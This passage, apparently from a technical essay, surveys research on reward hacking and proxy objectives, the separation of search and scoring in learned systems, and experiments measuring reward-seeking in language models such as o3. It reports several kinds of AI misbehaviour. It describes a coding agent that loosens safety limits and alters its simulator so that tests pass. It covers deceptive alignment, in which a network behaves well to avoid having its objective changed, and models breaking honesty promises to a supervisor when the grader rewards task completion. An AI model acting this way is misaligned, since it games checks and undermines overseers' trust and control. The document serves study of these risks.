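This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so s and V are both 0.5. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so s is 0.4 and V is 1.4. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the owner prefers the second.

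Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.

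The proof uses *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of each visit count times its reward, so it is linear in the visit counts. Starting from a policy inside the open set, small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in any direction the process allows. Unless both totals increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. In the house, the robot could start by cleaning every room half the time, then clean the attic 5 percentage points less often and the kitchen 10 points more often. This change lowers the proxy by 0.05 and raises the value by 0.05.

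Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. A finite set of policies does allow exceptions. If we gradually change a reward function into its opposite, the first strict preference to change must become a tie before it can reverse. At that point, the new reward function differs from the original but contradicts none of its preferences. Lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 has this effect when the robot doesn't act at random.

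*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small mistake in this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, a proxy can only rank them as the intended value does, reverse that ranking, or score them equally, so there is no interesting exception. A guarantee for two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. So if the new policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired proxy, it is no worse in intended value.

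A hackable proxy may also be harmless. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. It is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic 95% of the time above always cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. But a perfect search with this proxy would choose to clean the whole house, which is what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues grant that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements of any size, including ones that no realistic training run would encounter.

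### The same result for prediction errors

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a corresponding theorem for an agent with the right reward function but an imperfect model of the world. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, and the ranking of policies under the agent's model differs from their ranking in the real world. Then, unless all the policies are equally good under the model or in the real world, some policy is better than another under the model but worse in the real world. The proof is harder because a policy's total reward is not linear in the transition probabilities.

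The paper also shows how far ahead an agent can plan before large disagreements become possible. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any event at the next step. If later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ). Disagreements in which both sides see a difference of more than ε are impossible if the effective horizon is at most

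H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, the largest reward available in one step, the bound on the horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1% is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps requires errors of no more than about 0.01%.

### How large the loss can be

A small error in a reward function can also add up, because the agent may collect it at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a goal worth M and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching the goal. The proxy is exact except that it gives M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If M is 100 and this takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the best policy for the proxy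 never reaches the goal. The 2e + d bound still holds, but e is the error on a whole policy, which includes the errors from every step.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the loss can exceed any chosen amount. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. A shared constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy increases with some attributes but leaves out at least one. A robot raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

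Suppose a video site trades revenue A against its users' well-being W, with the constraint e^A + e^W ≤ 2. The intended value is A + W, and both start at 0, which maximises it. A system that optimises revenue alone lowers W to make room for more A. But A can't rise above about 0.69, because e^A can't exceed 2, so each further equal gain in A requires a larger drop in W. If W can fall to −10, the intended value ends at about −9.3, and if W can fall to −1,000, it ends at about −999.

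The theorem requires that, for every level u, the possible states worth at least u form a *compact* set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and every attribute stays within finite limits. Under this condition, for any u, the proxy's optimum is worth less than u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

To see why, we can start from the possible state with the highest proxy among those worth at least u, which exists because the set is compact. We then lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The proxy's optimum scores at least as high as this new state, so it must also be worth less than u.

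Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the condition is necessary for a guarantee covering every such proxy. For instance, under the constraint A + W ≤ 0, where A is revenue and W is well-being, the robot can always gain a unit of revenue by giving up a unit of well-being. It can repeat this exchange forever without changing A + W.

In a world with fixed limits, the loss is finite and may be modest. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The intended value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a value of 16, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the value rises to 20, when all four are 5, and then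 falls to about 14.1, when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0.

The theorem doesn't cover proxies that include every attribute but give some the wrong weight. If the video site's proxy gave well-being 1% of the weight of revenue, the robot would stop at W ≈ −3.9, where the intended value is about −3.2, no matter how much lower W could go. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy while the robot is working.

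### When the loss begins

Optimising a proxy may at first increase the intended value and later reduce it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point geometrically. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and corners. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which total reward rises fastest.

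Suppose a search always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go through, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the intended value point less than 90° apart, the intended value rises until the search reaches the face, but it may fall after the search turns.

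Suppose the cleaning robot chooses how often to clean an attic and a kitchen. Each frequency can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the possible policies form a square. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning the kitchen. The owner also values cleaning the kitchen at 2, but keeps fragile things in the attic, so cleaning it is worth −1 to them.

| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy s | Intended value V |
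|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Search reaches the edge | 75% | 100% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Proxy's optimum | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

The robot raises the kitchen's frequency twice as fast as the attic's, because the kitchen has twice the reward. Once the kitchen's frequency reaches 100%, only the attic's can still increase, and V starts to fall.

A designer who doesn't know V may still know that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the search moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, V can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°. The designer can work out φ from the proxy alone, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The designer can therefore avoid lowering V by stopping the search when this gain falls below sin θ times the fastest rate.

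In the example, the angle between the two rewards is about 53°, and its sine is 0.8. The proxy gains √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 along the edge. The threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 ≈ 1.79. The gain along the edge is below this, so the rule stops the search when it reaches the edge, where V is 1.25.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy's rate of gain only declines along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case of any policy on the path. The worst case covers all reward functions of a given size within θ of the proxy, and allowing for all of them makes the rule cautious. If the owner had valued the attic at 2 and the kitchen at 1, the angle would have been only 37° and continuing to the corner would have raised V from 2.5 to 3, but the rule would still have stopped at the edge. The rule is also limited to policies on the path, so it can miss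 better ones elsewhere, such as cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth 2 to the original owner.

The researchers tested the theory on grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes, with randomly drawn rewards. The intended value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule's inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in its theorem. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ.

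### Staying close to a familiar policy

Designers often choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of traffic among human drivers. The intended goal is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time, but this correlation breaks down when a learning algorithm maximises speed.

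Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy, which the definition of a hackable pair does not require.

They prove a lower bound on the true reward of a policy that stays close to the base policy. To measure closeness, let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of time that the new and base policies spend on each combination x of state and action, and define

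χ² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Let σ_s and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Then

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) [(gain in s)/σ_s − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. When both rewards are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, whose standard deviation under the base policy is √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

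Gans's language model, where r is about 0.88 and the reward overrates a rare third response, shows how this works.

| How the system chooses | χ² | Guaranteed change in acceptability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.83 | at least +0.078 | +0.101 |
| Best of 10 | 2.03 | at least +0.060 | +0.065 |
| Best of 19 | 5.03 | at least −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Always the third response | 49 | at least −0.373 | −0.343 |

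The bound guarantees an improvement for the first two rows and allows a loss for the others. It also explains how the search through a thousand candidates could produce a loss despite a correlation of 0.994. Moving from a random choice to a single candidate gives χ² = 999. At that value the bound allows a loss of about 501, and the actual loss was 499.5.

The KL divergence of a change can be small even when its χ² divergence is very large. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was about 0.02 and the χ² divergence was about a million.

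If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The new policy may still be good, because an agent that discovers a much better way to do its job may have to behave in ways for which nobody has checked the proxy.

### An agent that knows how the world works

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extremely capable agent that knows the probability of every outcome under every policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must fix the proxy in advance without knowing these probabilities. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

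The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and do little good or harm. The *primordial value* is the best average result from competently maximising a reward function that contains no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be much lower, because a powerful agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

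A catastrophe is an average result below a chosen threshold T between these baselines. T can be as high as the contemporary value, so results only slightly worse than those of the useless robot can count as a catastrophe. In the paper's more serious example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a risk of a major blackout.

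The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the intended value to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first lands heads with probability T, and the second with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on.

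In the paper's simplest case, outcomes are either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. We can sort them at random into 1/p groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will learn which group it is, but the designer can't know in advance, so the proxy has to favour safe outcomes in many groups. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and T is 0.5. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. With a million groups, the proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits.

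That is only about 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is impractical. Marklund and colleagues argue that it is impractical because a single outcome, as a full record of the agent's future observations, might take terabytes to specify, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But for D itself to reach a terabyte, the second coin would have to land heads less than once in 2^(8 trillion) tosses. Nobody has measured D or p for a real system.

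The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since anyone who knows that a nationwide blackout is bad knows something about a vast number of outcomes. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. Now p is the chance of reaching a cluster, which can be much higher than the chance of producing an exact outcome. Marklund and colleagues suggest that p may still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a cluster are all attainable or all unattainable, but this is doubtful for broad clusters. The electricity company's agent can't ensure an exact sequence of future sensor readings, but it can nearly always leave the code alone. If the results of leaving the code alone form one cluster, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about D bits.

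The theorem also assumes that the agent has complete knowledge. No existing system can forecast the results of every policy, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly results worsen as an agent's knowledge improves. Developers therefore can't use it to determine which level of capability is dangerous.

The theorem also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. It doesn't cover an objective that forbids the action of altering the simulator, or one that rewards an agent for imitating human engineers. But a designer who scores only actions can't reward an agent for curing cancer by a method that nobody knows. According to the abstract, the results extend to any objective from modern industrial AI development. According to the conclusion, however, developers often deploy AI systems with fixed parameters, and these systems do not explicitly optimise an objective based on outcomes. The paper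 leaves for future work whether they behave as if they did.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it gently enough. In their setup, the policies that are best when nobody has any information start out equally likely, and the agent reweights them by exp(λs(π)). Gans's model of reinforcement learning uses the same reweighting, except that a larger λ here means stronger optimisation.

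For a small λ, the average intended value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between s(π) and V(π) across the starting policies. If this covariance is positive on average, a little optimisation helps. Even a proxy that carries very little information about the intended value can meet this condition.

The theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*, is that for any positive number of bits there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a λ, that together give a result better than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. If the proxy also has less information than the first theorem requires, then under that theorem's assumptions it leads to catastrophe when the agent fully optimises it.

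Gans's example has a similar pattern, but Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. If a given proxy has a negative covariance with the intended value, even gentle optimisation reduces the intended value. The theorem also does not provide a way to find a good λ without measuring the intended value.

### Which conclusions hold for every imperfect proxy

| Result | Proxies covered | Main conditions | Conclusion |
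|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Any that ranks policies differently from V, unless s or V is constant | The policies include an open set | Some change of policy raises s and lowers V |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Those that omit an attribute | Compactness, and an omitted attribute that can fall far enough | The proxy's optimum is worse than any chosen level |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Those within a known angle of V | The search stops when the rule requires | V doesn't fall |
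| Laidlaw and colleagues | Those that correlate with V under a base policy | The new policy stays close to the base policy | V rises if s rises by enough |
| Marklund and colleagues, first theorem | Those with too little information about V | A perfectly informed agent, and independent rewards on outcomes | The average result is catastrophic |
| Marklund and colleagues, Goldilocks' Law | At least one with little information | Suitably gentle optimisation | The result beats the contemporary value |

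Only the theorem by Skalse and colleagues comes close to covering every imperfect proxy, and it doesn't imply that optimisation will do any harm. The robot whose proxy slightly undervalued the kitchen still cleaned the whole house. The predictions of serious harm depend on further facts, such as whether the proxy ignores something people care about and whether that thing can get much worse.

The two safety guarantees also need information that the proxy can't supply. To use the stopping rule, a designer has to know how far the proxy's direction might be from the intended one. The correlation bound requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Expert judgements could provide such estimates, but the guarantees would then be only as reliable as those judgements.

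## Whether search and scoring can be separated in learned systems

The theorems about proxies assume that a system has a score and a procedure that maximises it. In a planner written by hand, both are explicit in the code. A neural network is a long list of numbers adjusted by training, none of which is labelled as a score. If the network has learned to search for good plans, it may contain its own score, which may differ from the one its developers used in training.

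### Retargeting the search

In 2022 an alignment researcher proposed using this possibility to *retarget the search*. The proposal assumes that training produces a general search process inside the network, which takes in a description of almost any goal and returns a plan for reaching it. It also assumes that the network represents the world in concepts close to human ones, such as "what the user intends". With good enough tools for inspecting networks, developers could find the concept they want the system to pursue and the place where the search takes in its goal, then connect the two.

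Operators of V-JEPA 2's robot planner change its goal by supplying a new goal picture, without changing the predictor or the search. Retargeting would similarly change the goal of a search that no engineer had designed.

Researchers often divide giving an AI system a goal into two problems. *Outer alignment* means choosing an objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment* means getting the trained system to pursue that objective instead of another it picked up in training. According to its author, retargeting would remove the inner problem and leave the outer one, so someone would still have to find a target whose error, e, is small. The author also expected that developers would have to repeat retargeting during training, while the search was only partly formed. The author doubted that the procedure was robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong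 target could be disastrous.

### Shortcuts that depend on the goal

Critics of the proposal objected that an efficient search uses many shortcuts that suit one goal. The heuristic in A* is an example. Suppose the parcel robot should now go to the yard, but A* keeps the estimates it had for the office. After the mail room, it examines the gallery (f = 3), the office (4) and the corridor (5) before the yard (8). It still finds the right route, because only one route leads there. But the estimate at the yard is 3 minutes when the true remaining time is 0, so the proof that A* returns a fastest plan no longer applies.

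The reply is that a program can often work out new shortcuts for a new goal. Straight-line distance comes from a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem that drops some constraints, here the walls. The same method works for any destination. If the straight-line times to the yard are 4.1 minutes from the gallery and 5.7 from the corridor, the new f values are 5.1 for the gallery, 7.7 for the corridor and 5 for the yard, so A* goes to the yard at once.

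Other shortcuts are harder to replace. A strong chess engine searches through moves using a method that would suit many goals, but it evaluates positions with a function tuned for winning and looks up endgames in tables of wins, draws and losses. Someone who wanted the engine to keep as many pawns as possible would have to rebuild both the function and the tables. Critics expect advanced AI systems to depend on similar shortcuts. Good shortcuts can make a search many times faster, so training will favour networks that have them, and a retargeted network may lose to competitors whose shortcuts still work.

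Defenders answer that a system able to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks can't depend only on shortcuts for one of them, and that narrower systems are less dangerous anyway. People often take on new jobs and work out how to do them. But people are far better at some tasks than at others, and the same may be true of a network with a new goal. The two sides disagree partly about how much competition there will be. If retargeted systems only have to work well enough, some lost efficiency is tolerable.

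### Where the selection happens

A second difficulty is that scoring may account for only a small part of the selection. Suppose there are 10^100 possible plans, and a network proposes a million of them and scores those. Narrowing 10^100 plans down to one takes about 332 halvings. Picking one plan from the million accounts for about 20 of these, and proposing the million accounts for the other 312. If training shaped the network to propose plans for the old goal, a new score can only pick the best of those plans.

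The same limit applies to best-of-n sampling, where the scorer is a separate program that can be replaced. A new reward model can change which of the n responses the system returns, but not which responses the language model writes. In Gans's three-response system, for example, any reward model can only select from those three responses.

Defenders of retargeting reply that the proposals can depend on the goal too. A general search often calls itself on smaller problems. To deliver a parcel to another city, it might first plan how to reach the station and then which train to take. Developers would change only the outermost goal, and the search would generate suitable smaller goals. This is a coherent design, but training might not produce it. If a network only ever needs one outermost goal, nothing in training requires that goal to be kept in a replaceable form, and it might end up built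 into every part of the network.

A network may also have no score. A parcel robot trained in a single building could learn to turn left at the mail room and right at the gallery, and reach the office without comparing any routes. Any function, even a lookup table, maximises a score that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, so calling the robot an optimiser in this sense doesn't predict what it would do in a new building. Retargeting needs a score that the network computes and uses to choose its plan, so that changing the score changes the plan.

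### A search that produces another search

Training is a search over settings of the network's parameters θ, and its score is the average reward R(θ) on the training tasks. Search and score are clearly separate here, because the reward usually comes from separate code or a separate model. Any planning that the trained network does is a different search, over plans, and may have its own score. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that plans in this way a *mesa-optimiser*, its internal objective a *mesa-objective*, and the reward used in training the *base objective*.

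Training keeps parameter settings that lead to high reward on the training tasks. It does not copy the base objective into the network, and several internal objectives may earn equally high reward on those tasks. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, developers reward a robot for a clean floor, and it learns to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty one. Both objectives lead to a clean floor during training, but the robot later finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. In another example, the robot learns to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner and later vacuums the soil out of a potted plant.

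*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a simple game, in which developers rewarded a network for collecting a coin but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both behaviours earned the same reward.

Even a perfect search over parameters would not remove this ambiguity, because R gives the same score to any two networks that behave identically on every training task. Other features of training, such as a tendency to find simple solutions, may still favour one of them. More varied tasks help separate such networks. For example, if coins appeared in many places, a network that always ran right would lose reward.

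However, varied tasks do not expose every wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective. Such a network would earn a high reward on any task where it expected misbehaviour to reduce its reward.

### Planning inside trained networks

Researchers have found planning in some small networks by examining their internal activity. They often test for it with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

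Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban from rewards, with no built-in planning procedure. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers, to read the network's future moves from its internal activity. They then altered that activity to represent different plans, and the network's moves changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. The network's planning resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

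*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of this type. Some of the network's internal channels store paths by recording the direction in which a box will leave each square. Other parts extend these paths one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

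This is recognisably a search, but the rules that extend some paths and erase others together take the place of a separate step that lists complete plans, scores them and returns the highest. Moving a target square redirects the plan, because paths grow backwards from the targets, but a different kind of goal, such as leaving every box against a wall, would probably require new rules.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network used by the program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with an explicit tree search, but the study tested the network alone. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity on the squares involved in later moves also had an unusually large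 effect on the move it suggested. So the network does look ahead, although following one promising line is not the same as comparing many.

The closest thing to a test of retargeting is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze game. The researchers found eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By changing them, they could send the network to some other squares, but their control was only partial. The network had several copies of the location information and pursued more than one goal, depending on the situation, so no single slot held its goal.

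These networks show that training on rewards can produce a planner without anyone designing it. But they are all tiny compared with a modern language model, and each learned one game, so we can't conclude from them that a larger network would keep its search and its goal in separate places. The maze network suggests that the two aren't always cleanly separated, even in a simple case.

### Whether models side with their grader

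Developers can learn about a language model's objectives indirectly, by changing what the model believes and seeing how its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this method to look for *reward-seeking*. They call the automated process that scores a model's outputs its *grader*, and define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

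Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward, so it can't reason about one. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Its outputs look just like those of a model trying to do what its developers want.

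To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues gave them false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on roughly 9,200 invented documents each, including news articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows its grader should write comprehensions in the first case and loops in the second. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

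The researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with another party's because an earlier version of the test had failed. That version changed the model's beliefs about only one party's preferences, and models inferred the others' preferences from the change. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them.

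Let R₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ the rate when they swap sides. The researchers measure the gap as

logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preferences. The logarithms make changes in common and rare behaviours comparable, since a rate that starts at 98% can rise by at most two percentage points. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to satisfy the grader, one to satisfy the users and one to satisfy OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences each model had learned to satisfy.

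They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

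In a further test, the conflict mattered more than coding style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

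In each condition, OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it read the documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke fewer promises than before in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

The experiment is close to retargeting. Changing one belief redirected how the model used its coding knowledge, most of which presumably stayed the same. This suggests that the late version keeps its beliefs about what is rewarded at least partly separate from its knowledge of how to do it. But a simple rule such as "check what the grader rewards, then do that" would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that the model searches through plans. It also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from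 one that uses approval as a means to something else.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a representation of a grader can affect behaviour without working as a score that ranks plans.

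In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it doesn't refute the result for o3. But it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and found that the trend varied between evaluations.

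The type of training also matters. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

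Suppose a model trains on 2,000 tasks, and a strategy becomes twice as common, relative to everything else, after every 100 tasks on which it succeeds. Suppose also that, at the start, working out what the grader rewards is only a thousandth as common as a habit that suits one environment.

| | Growth of the specialised habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
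| One environment, 2,000 tasks | about 1,000,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | 0.001 |
| Ten environments, 200 tasks each | 4-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | about 260 |

With one environment, both strategies succeed on every task and the habit keeps its lead. With ten environments, training exercises each habit on only a tenth of the tasks, but exercises reward-seeking on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a different toy model, in which a strategy that starts out rarer can still dominate if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

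But sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works in many environments, so the same calculation would favour it over narrow habits. Variety alone doesn't favour either of these general strategies over the other. Reward-seeking earns more on tasks where the grader rewards something users don't want, so a grader with many faults promotes it more than a good one does. If the grader were always right, the reward wouldn't favour either strategy.

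In the earlier coin example, more varied levels would expose a network that always runs right, but not a capable reward-seeker, which adapts to whatever each task rewards.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Some alignment researchers argue that developers should avoid building agents that aim for plans an evaluator will rate highly. An argument from 2022 starts from the optimiser's curse, which is especially severe for long plans because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent whose only aim is a high rating also has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. In the argument's example, one child cares about working hard and another cares only about what their mother would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, they find more and more ways to earn the judgement without doing the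 work.

Critics reply that any planner has to compare plans, and that whatever compares them is an evaluator, even if it is part of the agent's own values. An agent that considers only a few sensible plans still chooses the best of those, and people who plan this way still fall for scams. A developer who gives up strong search might also lose to competitors who don't.

The original argument answers part of this, because choosing among plans that seem natural is different from finding the highest-rated plan of all. In Gans's example, a search for the highest reward returns the third response, which has an acceptability of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, Gans's formula uses the same evaluator and still favours responses with a high reward, but it returns the third one only about 4% of the time, and the average acceptability is 0.82.

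The two sides are partly discussing different things. The optimiser's curse can occur without any intent to deceive, but an agent's aim matters once it can discover the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the parcel robot learns that its camera can't detect glass. If it aims to keep vases intact, it has a reason to get a better camera, whereas if it aims for a high rating from its present evaluator, it has a reason to keep the old one and take route A. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that understand how they make decisions. It also assumes that developers can produce an agent that aims to keep the vases intact, and the experiments with o3 suggest that reinforcement learning sometimes produces something closer to an agent that aims for a high rating.

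### Where the division holds

To test in practice whether search and scoring can be separated in a learned system, someone can replace the score, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the system searches as well for the new goal as it did for the old one.

| System | What happens when someone replaces the score |
|---|---|
| A* with a heuristic that it recomputes for each goal | The search works as before |
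| V-JEPA 2's planner | The search works as before, within the limits of the predictor |
| Reinforcement learning, as a search over parameters | Training works as before, but the network may learn a different objective from the new score |
| Best-of-n sampling from a language model | The selection changes, but the proposals don't |
| Chess engine with an evaluation tuned for winning | The search runs, but many of its shortcuts are useless |
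| Sokoban and maze networks | No separate score to replace, though changing some internal activity redirects the network |
| Network that follows fixed habits | There is no score to replace |

The division is exact for the first three, because their designers wrote the search to accept any score of the right form. It is approximate for best-of-n sampling and the chess engine, because the proposals or the shortcuts still reflect the old goal. It is even less exact for the Sokoban and maze networks, and it doesn't describe a network of fixed habits at all.

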